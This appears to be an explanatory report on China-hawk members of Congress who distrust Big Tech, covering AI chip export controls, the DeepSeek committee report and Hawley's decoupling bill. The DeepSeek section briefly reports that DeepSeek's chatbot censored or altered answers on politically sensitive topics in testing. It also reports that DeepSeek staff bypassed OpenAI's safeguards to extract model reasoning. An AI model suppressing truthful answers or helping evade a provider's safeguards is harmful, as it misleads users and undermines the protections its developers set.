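# Members of Congress who want to beat China in AI and also distrust Big Tech

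## Who are these members, and what do they distrust?

Several members of the United States Congress want to deny China advanced artificial intelligence and also distrust Big Tech, the largest American technology companies, which build it. They are China hawks, who treat China as the main adversary of the United States and favour cutting its access to American technology, money and markets. They do not all distrust the same companies. Some distrust Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, while others distrust Meta, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is the clearest example. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party shares some of his views, as do the Republicans and Democrats who jointly sponsor bills to limit chip sales to China.

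These members all face the same objection, the race argument that the United States must not burden its AI companies because China would then take the lead.

### The race argument

"Whoever wins AI wins," President Donald Trump said in Ireland in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone public with fears about the companies' products, and members of both parties were pushing bills. In a post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and said President Xi Jinping had announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

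House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that companies can slow down on their own if they want to, but that Congress cannot impose a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had made a fuller version of this argument on his podcast in June. He said the winner gets trillions of dollars of investment and millions of jobs, but that it matters more that "whatever country wins, their values will suffuse AI." Townhall (2026) reported that Cruz expects a Chinese victory to spread surveillance, propaganda and social control through the technology itself.

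The argument is that American rules slow American companies, that China will not slow down to match, and that coming second would be worse than whatever the rules might have prevented. Most of the dispute is about the first claim, where these remarks are vaguest. Johnson's sentence is only about a ban on developing AI, which is a very different burden from a duty to test a model before release.

By September 2026, according to Basu, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were calling for a slower pace, so Trump and Johnson were defending the companies against restraints that their own chiefs had begun to ask for. Trump's allies in Silicon Valley explained this by saying that the leading companies wanted rules that would lock in their position.

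### The fight over state AI laws in 2025

A year earlier, the companies' lobbyists had used the race argument to push for a ban on state AI regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if each provision directly affects the budget, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. States could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned that a loophole also put all $42 billion of federal broadband money at risk.

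Supporters said that fifty sets of state rules would hold American companies back. "We're in a race with China," said Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-backed lobby group. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, predicted that a hodgepodge of state laws would slow AI development and "give our adversaries a leg up".

Hawley opposed the ban from the start. "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that," he said in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*. He thought a party of individual rights should let states defend a person's right to protect private information and an artist's right to protect songs and writing. His reasons had nothing to do with China. In June his office confirmed to Roll Call (2025) that he was drafting an amendment with Democrats to remove Cruz's revised text.

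The amendment that succeeded came from Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, rather than from Hawley. Blackburn had first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted child safety laws and Tennessee's law against AI copies of a musician's voice. On the evening of 30 June she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cantwell had already offered the same text that day with another Democrat, Edward Markey, according to her own account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn said the compromise "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in Hendrix (2025), *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*.

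The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban after four in the morning on 1 July, but the tally doesn't show that 99 senators distrust Big Tech. Cruz voted to strike his own provision once the deal had collapsed. He had proposed a voice vote, which records no names, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one (Axios, 2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, pointing out that hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. A few Republican defectors and a nearly solid Democratic bloc defeated it, along with a majority of Republican governors, who wanted to keep their own laws. Some of those governors cared more about states' rights than about the companies.

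Each side said China favored the other. Cruz listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium", and Kelly told Axios (2025) that China would benefit from its defeat. Neither offered evidence, but Republicans kept using the argument after the moratorium failed. Late in 2025, Trump moved against state AI laws on his own authority. In March 2026, Johnson and other House Republicans endorsed a White House plan for national rules to "beat China in the global AI race", Salcedo (2026) reported in *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy*.

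### Loyalty and power

Members who resist the race argument make two different complaints about American companies, and they often make them in the same breath.

The concern about loyalty is that American companies strengthen China by selling to it, investing in it or doing research there. Under the Select Committee's early scrutiny, for example, investors on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley learned that they had to watch what they funded in China, according to ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024). In AI, the complaint is mostly about Nvidia, and the usual remedy is export controls, which forbid selling certain goods or technology to a country without a government licence.

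The concern about power is that a few companies hold too much wealth and control over Americans, whatever those companies do abroad. In August 2026 Hawley chaired a hearing on surveillance pricing, which means charging customers different prices based on what AI infers from their personal data. He called the practice "one of the biggest scams in American history". Kuttner (2026), in *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)*, noted that the witness list read like a roster of progressive critics of corporations.

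The two complaints differ in whether they depend on business in China. If companies closed every office, lab and sales account they had there, the complaint about Nvidia's chip sales would disappear, but the complaint about surveillance pricing would remain.

Johnson is concerned about technology companies' loyalty but not their size, and a company could do everything he asks and still grow larger and richer. He expressed the concern about loyalty politely in a March 2026 speech to technology executives, published by the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson as *Speaker Johnson: America Will Win the AI Race*. He urged government to resist "the siren song of control" and asked industry to be a "patriotic partner". He complained of supply chains that depend on adversaries and of companies that focus only on quarterly results. He wanted data centres and chip plants on American soil, and American AI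 kept away from rivals.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. These restrictions would apply equally to American companies with and without Chinese customers.

### Hawley before 2025

Hawley's concern about power came first. As attorney general of Missouri, he opened an antitrust investigation of Google in 2017, and he entered the Senate in 2019. His book *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021) compares the heads of Google, Facebook, Amazon and their peers to the late nineteenth-century railway and oil barons, and presents Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts as the model for dealing with them. Simon & Schuster dropped the book after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and the conservative publisher Regnery released it that May. In April 2021, Hawley introduced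 a bill to ban companies worth more than $100 billion from buying any other company.

Hawley was also already focused on China in November 2019, when he chaired a hearing on companies that expose Americans' data to Beijing. Apple and TikTok both declined to appear, and Hawley criticized Apple, an American company, for storing user data in China. His concern about loyalty therefore predates chatbots by several years. His best-known law, the No TikTok on Government Devices Act, is narrower. Congress passed it inside a spending bill in December 2022 to keep the Chinese-owned video app off federal phones and computers. It is a China hawk's measure and places no requirements on American technology companies.

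Hawley addressed both Big Tech and China in a one-page framework for AI legislation, which he issued in September 2023 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. People harmed by AI could sue, and the companies could not invoke Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The senators also called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia. They evidently saw no tension between licensing American developers and outcompeting Chinese ones, although they did not argue the point in the framework. It was an outline and never became law.

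Since then Hawley has introduced bills on chatbots, copyright, layoffs and AI collaboration with China. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* lists these bills alongside his break with Cruz over state laws.

### The House Select Committee

The committee, whose official name includes the phrase "strategic competition", usually calls itself the Select Committee on China. The U.S. House of Representatives created it through *H. Res. 11* in January 2023. The Speaker appoints up to 16 members, no more than seven of them after consulting the minority leader. The committee cannot act on any bill. Its "sole authority" is to investigate and recommend policy, which it does through hearings, letters and reports.

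The House Select Committee on China's *Rules of the Select Committee* let the chair alone issue subpoenas, so a company that ignores a letter risks a legal order for its documents. The committee has also given other committees ideas. Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026), credit it with giving Congress a head start on rules for American investment abroad, among other things. They add that it has generally reflected the priorities of the majority that created it.

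John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has chaired the House select committee on China since April 2024, when its first chair, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, left Congress. Moolenaar promised to stop the Chinese Communist Party from "stealing our technology, co-opting businesses, and harassing people on American soil", according to Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (2024). "Co-opting" could mean that the businesses are victims or accomplices. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) until January 2026. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents a Silicon Valley district in California, replaced him.

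The committee does not reject the idea of a race. At a June 2025 hearing on AI, its chair asked how the United States could "stay ahead in this defining race" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). It differs from Johnson mainly over what to demand of American companies. The terms "open-weight" and "distillation" come up constantly in its work, notably in its April 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy the other's abilities cheaply.

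The House Select Committee on China may not outlast the current Congress. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and the new majority will decide in January whether to renew the committee. Moolenaar has asked them to keep it, citing the "high-stakes technology competition in AI" in a committee statement.

### Where other members stand

Beyond Hawley and the committee, the members are only loosely connected. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, agree on little besides chips. Their GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced processors, and Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi took up a House version in October 2025, according to the House Select Committee on China. Brian Mast of Florida chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Tom Cotton of Arkansas chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. Both are Republicans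 with their own chip bills.

The table sorts measures and statements rather than people, because several members appear on both sides.

| Member | Bill or statement | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021) | Power |
| Hawley | Bill to cut AI ties with China (2025) | Loyalty |
| Hawley, Blumenthal | AI framework (2023) | Power, with export controls added |
| Warren | Plan to break up Amazon, Google and Facebook (2019) | Power |
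| Banks, Warren | GAIN AI Act (2025) | Loyalty |
| Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi | House version of the GAIN AI Act (2025) | Loyalty |
| Mast | AI OVERWATCH Act (2025), to let Congress block chip sales | Loyalty |
| Cotton | Chip Security Act (2025), to make chips' locations checkable | Loyalty, loosely: the main target is smuggling |
| Cotton, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar | Bill to stop dominant platforms buying rivals (2021) | Power |
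| Blackburn | Statement on leaving the deal with Cruz (2025) | Power |

The 2025 entries about loyalty mostly concern chips, which in practice means Nvidia. The entries about power concern Amazon, Google and Facebook, or no specific company. Warren and Hawley, who are at opposite ends of the Senate politically, have the longest records on both issues.

Cruz is at the edge of the group. He is as hawkish on China as anyone in the table, and he also distrusts the companies. "Tech companies have been bad actors from almost the very beginning," he said in the June 2026 podcast, but he added that he would much rather take on their excesses than a communist government. Hawley could say the same about the companies, but Cruz treats the two dangers as a choice and puts the companies second. That is why he spent the summer of 2025 trying to free them from state law despite his distrust.

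## What did the House committee's DeepSeek report find, and what followed for Nvidia?

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning problems. The report has only eleven pages of text. It finds that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers, copied American models and runs on restricted Nvidia chips, but the evidence for these four findings is very uneven.

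### Data, censorship and copying

Part of the committee's finding about user data is indisputable. DeepSeek collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns. It acknowledges in its privacy policy that it sends data to China, where the law can compel companies to share it with the state. American chatbots also keep chat histories, and the committee did not object to that.

The link to China Mobile is weaker. Feroot Security, a cybersecurity firm, found code in DeepSeek's login page that connects to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed" but still called the app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. The committee showed that the Chinese state could demand the data but cited no case in which it had done so.

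Anyone with the app can check that DeepSeek avoids subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. The committee reported that the chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. That figure comes from Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models. Promptfoo counted 1,156 censored questions, so its full list must have had about 1,360. It chose subjects that Beijing is known to censor, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often DeepSeek censors answers in ordinary use.

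The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied leading American models through distillation. It wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used OpenAI models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI also cited R1's phrasing, which resembled that of its own models.

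The account records would be strong evidence, but the committee kept OpenAI's document on file and published only an extract. The resemblance is weaker evidence, since the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing, and any model trained on it can pick up the same patterns. OpenAI thought DeepSeek had probably also used open-source models to make training data. I would be surprised if no distillation had happened, but readers of the report have to trust OpenAI, a competitor, for most of the evidence.

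The committee's wording is also inconsistent. It used "Potential Unauthorized Distillation" in the section heading, but "unlawful" techniques and "stealing" in the summary. The only rule the committee cited against distillation was OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using its output to build competing models. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract, but the committee did not argue the separate legal question of whether it is also theft.

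### The 60,000 chips

The chip finding damaged Nvidia the most. It rests on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips of four types. The committee described "tens of thousands" of them as "currently restricted". The word "currently" matters because the rules changed several times while DeepSeek and its sister company High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder, were buying chips.

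| Chip | Estimated number | When sales to China began to need a licence | Could a Chinese company have bought it lawfully without one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | August 2022 | Yes, until then |
| H100 | 10,000 | August 2022, before Nvidia shipped it in volume | No |
| H800 | 10,000 | October 2023 | Yes, until then |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 | Yes, until days before the report |

Nvidia designed the H800 to fit under the 2022 export limits and the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits, so DeepSeek and High-Flyer could have bought as many as 50,000 of the 60,000 chips lawfully. The lawful number may be lower, because nobody has published the purchase dates and some H800s may have arrived after October 2023. If the estimate is right, someone got the other 10,000 chips, all H100s, into China unlawfully, though not necessarily with Nvidia's knowledge.

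The committee's recommendations support this reading. It asked the government to extend export controls to the H20, which made up half of the chips in the estimate. Nvidia disclosed the new licence requirement for the H20 on 15 April, the day before the report came out.

The committee pointed to Singapore as a route for smuggling chips. Nvidia attributed a large share of its sales to Singapore in its accounts, but less than 2% of its revenue came from chips shipped there. The committee asked whether Chinese customers were diverting the rest. Nvidia gave a different explanation in its annual report, that customers centralise their invoices in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere. The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people over the illegal export of chips to DeepSeek. But the news stories it cited reported that the charge was fraud, that the press had made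 the connection to Nvidia chips, and that a minister had said the servers "may contain" them.

### Two press releases

The two parties announced the report separately, and each changed its claims a little. The Republican release, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), wrongly applies the 85% figure to all of DeepSeek's responses. It also states as fact that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models", whereas the report called distillation "highly likely". Moolenaar added that DeepSeek had reportedly used chips "that should never have ended up in CCP hands", although American law had allowed the sale of most of the chip types on the list.

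In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the Democrats kept the hedge that the model "was likely trained" on such material and left out the 85% figure. But both parties put the 60,000 chips under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement", which prejudges when DeepSeek bought them.

The largest difference between the Republicans' and Democrats' lists of findings concerns Nvidia. Only the Republicans listed "Corporate Complicity", the finding that Huang had ordered a modified chip "specifically to exploit regulatory loopholes" after the October 2023 restrictions. The report includes this account but places it after the 2022 rules. According to the Wall Street Journal article that the committee cited, Nvidia had no time to design a new chip for China, so its engineers took the best existing one and cut its performance,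 partly by burning out some of the circuits. Democrats still joined the letter demanding that Nvidia explain its sales to China and Southeast Asia.

*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Nvidia said it complied with export laws, and that the company and Huang denied any chip smuggling was happening until the Justice Department brought indictments in 2025. That denial now looks wrong, but the claim of compliance is a fair answer on the H800, because a performance limit encourages companies to build products just below it. If the H800 was too powerful, officials had set the limit too high.

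But the committee's main objection was that American companies were "deliberately and knowingly supplying the most advanced chips permissible" to an adversary, not that Nvidia had broken the law. This reflects the concern about loyalty, because it treats a company as disloyal even if it follows every rule.

### Whom the committee trusted

The report treats OpenAI as a victim of DeepSeek and also relies on it as a witness. The committee quoted OpenAI's account at length without mentioning that the company competes with DeepSeek and stood to gain from restrictions on it. The "high confidence" that distillation had occurred came from unnamed "industry leaders." The report opens with a quotation from an anonymous AI executive, who put the American lead at about three months instead of eighteen. The committee treated Nvidia only as a suspect. Its argument doesn't address the fact that OpenAI needs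 Nvidia's chips as much as DeepSeek does, or that OpenAI and Nvidia both belong to what other members call Big Tech.

The recommendations divide the companies in the same way. The committee wanted chipmakers to track their customers, report to the Commerce Department and build location checks into some chips. It also wanted rewards for insiders who expose export violations, more money for enforcement, limits on renting American chips remotely, and a federal ban on buying Chinese AI models. For companies like OpenAI, it proposed security standards that could be a real burden but are meant to protect the companies' own models from theft and distillation. It also proposed cooperation on testing. None of the recommendations address the power of American AI labs over their users, their competitors or the government.

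The committee's mandate is competition with China, so its report on a Chinese company did not need to cover American monopolies. Still, the report shows how a member could be harsh on one large American company while treating another as a national asset. Hawley's 2023 framework, which included licences for developers, would have applied to OpenAI first.

### From the report to the defence bill

The committee continued to press Nvidia. In January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia's records showed its engineers helping DeepSeek to train models more efficiently on H800s. He acknowledged that nothing public at the time had tied DeepSeek to the Chinese military, so the complaint was again about lawful conduct. In March, Warren and Banks urged the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences to sell to China.

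Meanwhile members worked on five bills, several of which match the committee's recommendations closely.

| Bill | How it would work | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers would have to serve American buyers of advanced chips before Chinese ones. | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. | In the agreed defence package |
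| Remote Access Security Act | The department could stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. | Not in the package as a separate bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. | In the agreed defence package |
| MATCH Act | Washington would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China. | In the agreed defence package |

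Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it is hard to stop. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to strip the GAIN AI Act from that year's bill. Banks tried again in July 2026 and got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Within days Beijing had denounced the plan to include three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the wider bill.

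In November 2026, news reports alleged a connection between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for the Chinese government. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia partner that the U.S. government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later.

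The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the three bills now in the package before the allegations, but the allegations made them much harder to oppose. On 12 November, Speaker Johnson told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to the chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Johnson also says that Congress cannot halt AI development without losing to China. He can hold both positions because chip controls restrict Nvidia's sales abroad without limiting what OpenAI or Google builds at home.

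On 16 November the administration also began to require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy. The rental ban does much of what the Remote Access Security Act was meant to do, though a later administration could undo it more easily than it could a law.

Nvidia also became more conciliatory. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported the company's new measures on 30 November, days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Under one of them, Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out AI computing to run software that can track its processors. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, "and now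 you're saying you're for it?"

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs that committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the three bills needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says he gave it on 3 December, shortly before the hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, described this as the first time Scott had signalled support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. As of 5 December they had not released the final text, so none of the three was law.

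We also don't know what President Trump will do. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. That looks low to me now that Scott has agreed, though the negotiators could still weaken the text. They have already softened the MATCH Act, which would now require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning the work outright.

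### Do chip controls work?

Opponents of export controls can say that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built an excellent model despite them. Supporters can answer that it did so with chips the controls had failed to cover. The dates favour the supporters, because if up to five-sixths of DeepSeek's chips were bought lawfully, its success is a poor test of what a strict ban would do.

A strict ban would still have to be enforced, and past enforcement has been poor. SemiAnalysis, the source of the 60,000 estimate, now believes that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

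*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis's account of the evidence, starts from customs data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records in exports to China. Much of that gap arises because China counts where a server was made, while Taiwan counts where it was sent first. Prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much. *No Red Flags* estimates this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

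At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, so the public statistics support only part of the larger estimate. The rest depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Even 220,000 chips is more than twenty times the 10,000 H100s in the committee's report.

Megaspeed shows how such a trade could work without forged customs forms. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its ban to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world. About three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, with the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer. Because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper, sellers needed no licence to supply it. McGuire (2026)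 recounts this from New York Times reporting in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* and concludes that, at the least, Nvidia's compliance failed massively. Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew.

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours tighter controls, concludes that the government should not leave enforcement to the companies. He also notes that American rules still do not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. Opponents could conclude from the same history that each new rule leads to a new shell company. Both readings fit, but the rule of November 2026 seems to have had an effect quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had the firms that build its AI servers stop sending them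 to the Southeast Asian countries covered by the rule, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that counts Nvidia among its members, argues that the bills could undermine American competitiveness and complicate export policy. The most obvious cost is lost sales. Nvidia may lose less than it seems, since it has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on silicon, has more at stake and would bear a good part of the cost. It expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, and the MATCH Act would restrict those sales.

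The more serious objection is that controls build up China's own chip industry. Huang said in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls had failed, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and local companies had stepped in. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese developer who cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, whose engineers then get the money and experience. It is hard to say how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused, because Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022.

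The MATCH Act is the hawks' answer to this, since demand for Chinese chips helps Chinese chipmakers less if they cannot get the machines to produce them. Warren, who supports all three bills, explained at the hearing that together they would deny China chips, deny it the equipment to make chips, and put a tag on every chip that leaves the country. The MATCH Act depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which would have 150 days to align their own controls with those of the United States. It also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to build the machines themselves.

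## What would Hawley's decoupling bill do, and who would gain from it?

Hawley introduced S. 321 on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill would decouple the United States from China in AI by cutting nearly all trade, research and investment ties between the two countries in that field. It would also shut out the cheapest competitors of American companies such as OpenAI and Google.

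### What the bill bans

The bill's full text, archived by AGORA as *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), has five sections, three of which contain bans.

| Section | What Americans could no longer do | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Import AI technology or intellectual property from China, or export it there | 180 days after enactment | If wilful, 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Otherwise, a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
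| 4 | Do AI research in China, or with Chinese universities, labs or companies, or exchange research information with them | No date given, so on enactment | Fines of $100 million for an organisation and $1 million for an individual, loss of federal contracts, and no federal aid for five years |
| 5 | Invest in or lend to Chinese AI entities that help the military, help develop surveillance or are implicated in human rights abuses | One year after enactment | If wilful, 20 years in prison |

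Under section 4, the government could also sue for a second fine of the same size and for triple damages. Section 4 covers any Chinese university or company, since only section 5 requires a link to the military, surveillance or abuses.

The bill defines AI so broadly that a spreadsheet would qualify. The definition includes "any other artificial or automated system, software, or process that uses computation" to help make decisions, collect data or interact with people. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, concluded that it covers all software in existence.

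Section 3 is even broader, applying to any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI. The bill counts every copyrighted work as intellectual property, and AI companies train their models on books. Read literally, the section would therefore bar American bookshops from importing Chinese novels, and would treat typing an original paragraph into DeepSeek's chatbot as exporting a copyrighted work to China. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring either case, but the only limits would be those the Commerce Department wrote into its regulations, which it would have 90 days to issue.

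### The twenty-year prison term

The bill mentions no prison term, but Section 3 applies the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to anyone who wilfully breaks the bill's bans. Those penalties include up to 20 years in prison for an individual (govinfo, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). Latin Times (2025) correctly reported that maximum for Americans who knowingly download DeepSeek, but left out that a prosecutor would usually have to prove they knew the download was illegal.

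A post from the libertarian Mises Institute about Hawley's *Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act* wrongly applied the 20-year prison term to the whole bill, including its limits on research. Section 4, which contains those limits, has fines but no prison term. However, the bill would add the research offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, so the government could deport a permanent resident convicted of writing an AI paper with a colleague at a Beijing university.

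### Three cases

If an American student downloaded DeepSeek's weights, the trained parameters of its model, the most obvious rule to apply would be section 3's import ban. A student who knew about the ban would risk prison, and even one who didn't would risk a civil fine of up to $300,000. But the bill does not define "importation", although it borrows definitions of "export" and related terms from existing law. If the file came from an American server, the importer may be DeepSeek or the server's owner rather than the student. Section 3 also bans only importing, so a student who downloaded the model before the ban began could apparently keep running it. Section 4 might apply too, because it forbids transferring research information directly from a Chinese company, but it is unclear whether weights count as research information.

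If an American lab posts an open-weight model and a university in Beijing downloads it, Gupta and Reddie read section 3 as making this an export. Since the 1980s, federal policy has largely exempted openly shared basic research from export rules, but S. 321 has no such exemption. A lab that knew the law and could foresee Chinese downloads might be acting wilfully. Otherwise it would face a civil fine for each violation, and the bill does not specify whether a thousand downloads are one violation or a thousand. At $300,000 each, a thousand violations would cost the lab $300 million. Section 4 applies less clearly, because posting a file for anyone to download is not obviously an intentional transfer to a Chinese university.

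The bill would most clearly apply to Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. Section 4 bans Americans from doing AI research inside China, whatever its purpose, and gives them no time to wind it down. A $100 million fine is less than Microsoft's daily revenue, so losing its federal contracts would hurt far more. The bill refers to "any" contract but doesn't specify whether that includes contracts unrelated to AI. If the lab operates through a Chinese subsidiary, that subsidiary would be both a "United States person", because an American company controls it, and a Chinese "entity of concern". Microsoft's engineers in America could then break the law by working with their colleagues in Beijing.

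### Hawley's reasons

On the day he introduced the bill, Hawley asked on X why the country was letting "American tech giants like Microsoft" help China develop DeepSeek, and called it "insane". He did not say in the post what Microsoft had done for DeepSeek. In his office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he argued that all the money and data flowing into Chinese AI will eventually be used against the United States.

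This is the concern about loyalty with no trace of the concern about power, since Microsoft could satisfy it by leaving China.

Hawley understated the case for closing the Beijing lab, which trains engineers who can later take jobs at Chinese companies. Gupta and Reddie reply that Microsoft owns what the lab invents, such as Swin Transformer, an image-recognition model that won a best-paper award at a leading conference. Both points can be true, because owning a patent does not stop an employee from leaving. Gupta and Reddie also blame section 5 for the threat to such labs, describing it as a blanket ban on AI investment in China. The ban is narrower than that, and section 4, not section 5, would shut the lab.

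### Shared code and shared papers

Gupta and Reddie mainly object that American and Chinese AI are too intertwined to separate. PyTorch, the most popular software library for building neural networks, contains code from engineers at Chinese organisations. So do NumPy, which handles the underlying mathematics, and vLLM, which runs language models efficiently. American companies build their closed products on such libraries. To obey section 3, they would have to trace each contribution's origin, which industry and government still struggle to do even for software they already use.

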